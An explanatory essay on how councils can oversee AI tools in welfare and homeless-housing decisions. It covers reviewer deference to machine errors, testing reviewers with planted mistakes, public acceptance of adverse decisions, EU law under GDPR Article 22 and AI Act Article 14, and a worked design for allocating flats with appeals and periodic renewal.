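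Some reviewers are more likely than others to accept an AI's mistakes. In an experiment described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment measured only how often people accepted something false, not whether they noticed what the AI had left out. Noticing omissions may matter more in welfare cases, where the missing fact is often the one that entitles somebody to help.

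Reviewers may also defer because they misunderstand what the software does. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen with Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. Avola applies legal rules instead of learning patterns from data, so a caseworker might assume that it simply "implements the law" and stop looking for errors. If she misses one, the claimant wrongly loses the benefit, even though the caseworker makes the final decision according to the official register. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a council could check whether its own staff do this.

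The council can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Suppose it adds 50 files with known mistakes to a month's work, and the reviewers catch 20, or 40%. They also correct 30 genuine mistakes that month. If genuine mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 75 (30 divided by 0.4), and about 45 people received wrong decisions that an official had approved. The council could then give reviewers more time, or have them record their own decision before they see the machine's, and measure again. It should also plant some files in which the machine is right, to see how often reviewers replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

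Officials can instead watch the overall results without reading each file. They can cover far more decisions that way, and might notice that one district's refusals have doubled. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that officials who supervise this way detect harm to individuals late.

### Accepting a decision that goes against you

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that researchers studying human oversight focus on the reviewing official and should also examine whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Whether people accept a refusal may depend partly on their ability to do so, and a government that loses their acceptance will face more appeals and evasion.

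People will trade some accuracy for speed. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 Americans, who chose between a public servant who took eight weeks to decide a welfare claim and an AI that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. Those answering from their own point of view would give up about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved. Welfare claimants were more averse to the AI than non-claimants were. A council that surveyed all its residents would mostly be asking people who would never be wrongly rejected.

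Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a collective decision "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and arranged for every participant to lose every vote. Some had first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and views. Some could explore a chart of where other people stood, and hear recordings in which at least three people with different views explained the experiences behind those views.

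Seeing the chart raised people's trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their sense of understanding it by 0.77. The effect on their willingness to comply was about half as large and statistically uncertain (*p* = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview may have given people a larger stake in the process, so that losing annoyed them more. A council that invites people to tell their stories and then turns them down could provoke the same reaction.

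The experiment also shows why acceptance is poor evidence of fairness. To make everyone lose, the researchers showed supporters of the higher wage a selection of people who mostly opposed it, and showed opponents a selection who mostly favoured it. The votes decided nothing, yet the chart still raised trust. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but hearing their own recording reassured them. Abiri mentions a Chinese survey with a similar result, in which simply putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even when the policy censored online speech.

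A government can therefore use such studies to learn how to explain its decisions, as long as the people it decides against can also check what it tells them. None of these experiments followed people whom an AI had refused a home or a benefit, so they provide little evidence of how someone would feel after a refusal left them homeless for a winter.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side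 and contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives an organisation a reason to have an official approve everything at the end of the process. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract, even though the lender formally makes that decision.

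The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and helping judges apply the law to the facts. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and justice, while Article 22 continues to apply.

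Both laws rely heavily on human review, which the experiments suggest is unreliable unless someone tests it. A reviewer who knows she tends to defer may still do so. A council that wanted to meet the purpose of Article 14 could plant errors in its files now to test whether reviewers catch them, rather than wait until December 2027.

### Who gets the flats?

Los Angeles had more than 75,000 people sleeping outside shelters in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units for homeless people, most of them occupied. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) describes how the city has used a 35-question survey to score applicants' vulnerability from 0 to 17, and for years ranked them by score. White applicants tended to score higher than others. The survey didn't measure vulnerability accurately, and its creators had never meant it for matching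 people to homes. The city has since revised it and now uses the score to help decide who is eligible, but not to rank people. The researchers interviewed 13 local policymakers, who welcomed the idea of an AI matching tool if it was designed carefully and people worked alongside it.

Suppose a smaller city has 200 homeless applicants and 40 flats to allocate this year, and wants AI to help. The council must first choose a rule. It could house the people at greatest risk, or the people whose prospects a flat would improve most. As with allocating livers, Rawls's difference principle won't settle which rule to choose, though it is relevant to how many flats the city builds.

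Before anyone sees an algorithm's predictions, a council that allocates scarce housing should decide whether to favour households at higher or lower risk of becoming homeless again. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 458 people saw pairs of homeless households from St. Louis and chose which household in each pair should get a scarce place in long-term housing. Some consistently favoured the higher-risk household, and others favoured the lower-risk one. Seeing an algorithm's predictions pushed undecided people towards the lower-risk households. If a council bought the software first, its staff might change the rule without any debate.

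The council must also decide what equal treatment of groups means. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 80% would escape homelessness with a flat and 30% without one. In group B, which faces more discrimination from landlords and employers, the figures are 60% and 10%.

| Aim | Flats for A | Flats for B | A's members who escape homelessness | B's members who escape homelessness |
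|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of flats | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Equal outcomes | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The total is 60 under either policy, because a flat raises anyone's chances by 50 percentage points, so the council can't choose by asking which policy helps more people. Los Angeles faces a version of this problem. Black applicants there receive supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than other groups, but return to homelessness much more often. An engineer could quickly program either aim, but the choice belongs to the council, which has to defend it to the people in group A who get nothing under the second policy and to those in group B who do worse under the first.

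The council might choose to house those at greatest risk, with equal shares for the two groups. It would write down the rule, define risk, publish a draft and invite comments, including from people who sleep on the city's streets. Los Angeles withholds some details of its process from applicants, partly to stop them gaming it. Gaming is a real danger when a survey relies on people's own answers. Instead of withholding details, the council could publish the whole rule and check answers against medical and shelter records, making allowances for people who have no records.

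For the first six months, the system only gives advice. Officials decide every case before they see its ranking, and the council compares their decisions with the ranking. The council also runs each file through the system twice to check that the results are consistent. When Pokharel and colleagues had small language models rank households in this way, the correlation between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Those models are now old and were small even for their time, so the result is a reason to run the test but doesn't predict how a current model would do.

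If the results are good, the council can make the ranking a default. An official may change it but must write down why, because the change could reflect either something the records omit or a personal liking for the applicant. Every few months, the council plants errors to see whether officials still catch them. The machine could make binding decisions, subject to appeal, about simple facts, such as whether an applicant already rents a flat elsewhere. If two people tie for the last flat, the machine can draw lots, and the result can be final.

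An applicant whom the system ranks too low to get a flat receives a letter with the rule, the facts it relied on and her place in the queue. She can bring new evidence to an official who took no part in the first decision and has the power to change it. The council holds back two of the 40 flats until the appeals are over, so that an applicant who wins can still get one. If she wins because the system ignored nights she spent in a car, officials correct every file with the same mistake, including those of people who never appealed. The council could also let applicants opt out at the start and have a human decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) treats an appeal as a kind of voice and opting out as a kind of exit. It predicts that job applicants will value both more than a bias audit, which does not reopen individual cases.

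The system's authority expires after two years unless the council renews it. Before the vote, the council publishes how many people it housed, how many of them stayed housed, how often officials changed the ranking and how many appeals succeeded. Abiri would also let residents petition for a change to the rules at any time and require the authorities to answer. Throughout the two years, officials rank one file in ten by hand, so that the city still has people who can do the work if the council votes against renewal. If it does, the rule stays in force and the officials apply it themselves, starting with the applicants who were next in the queue.
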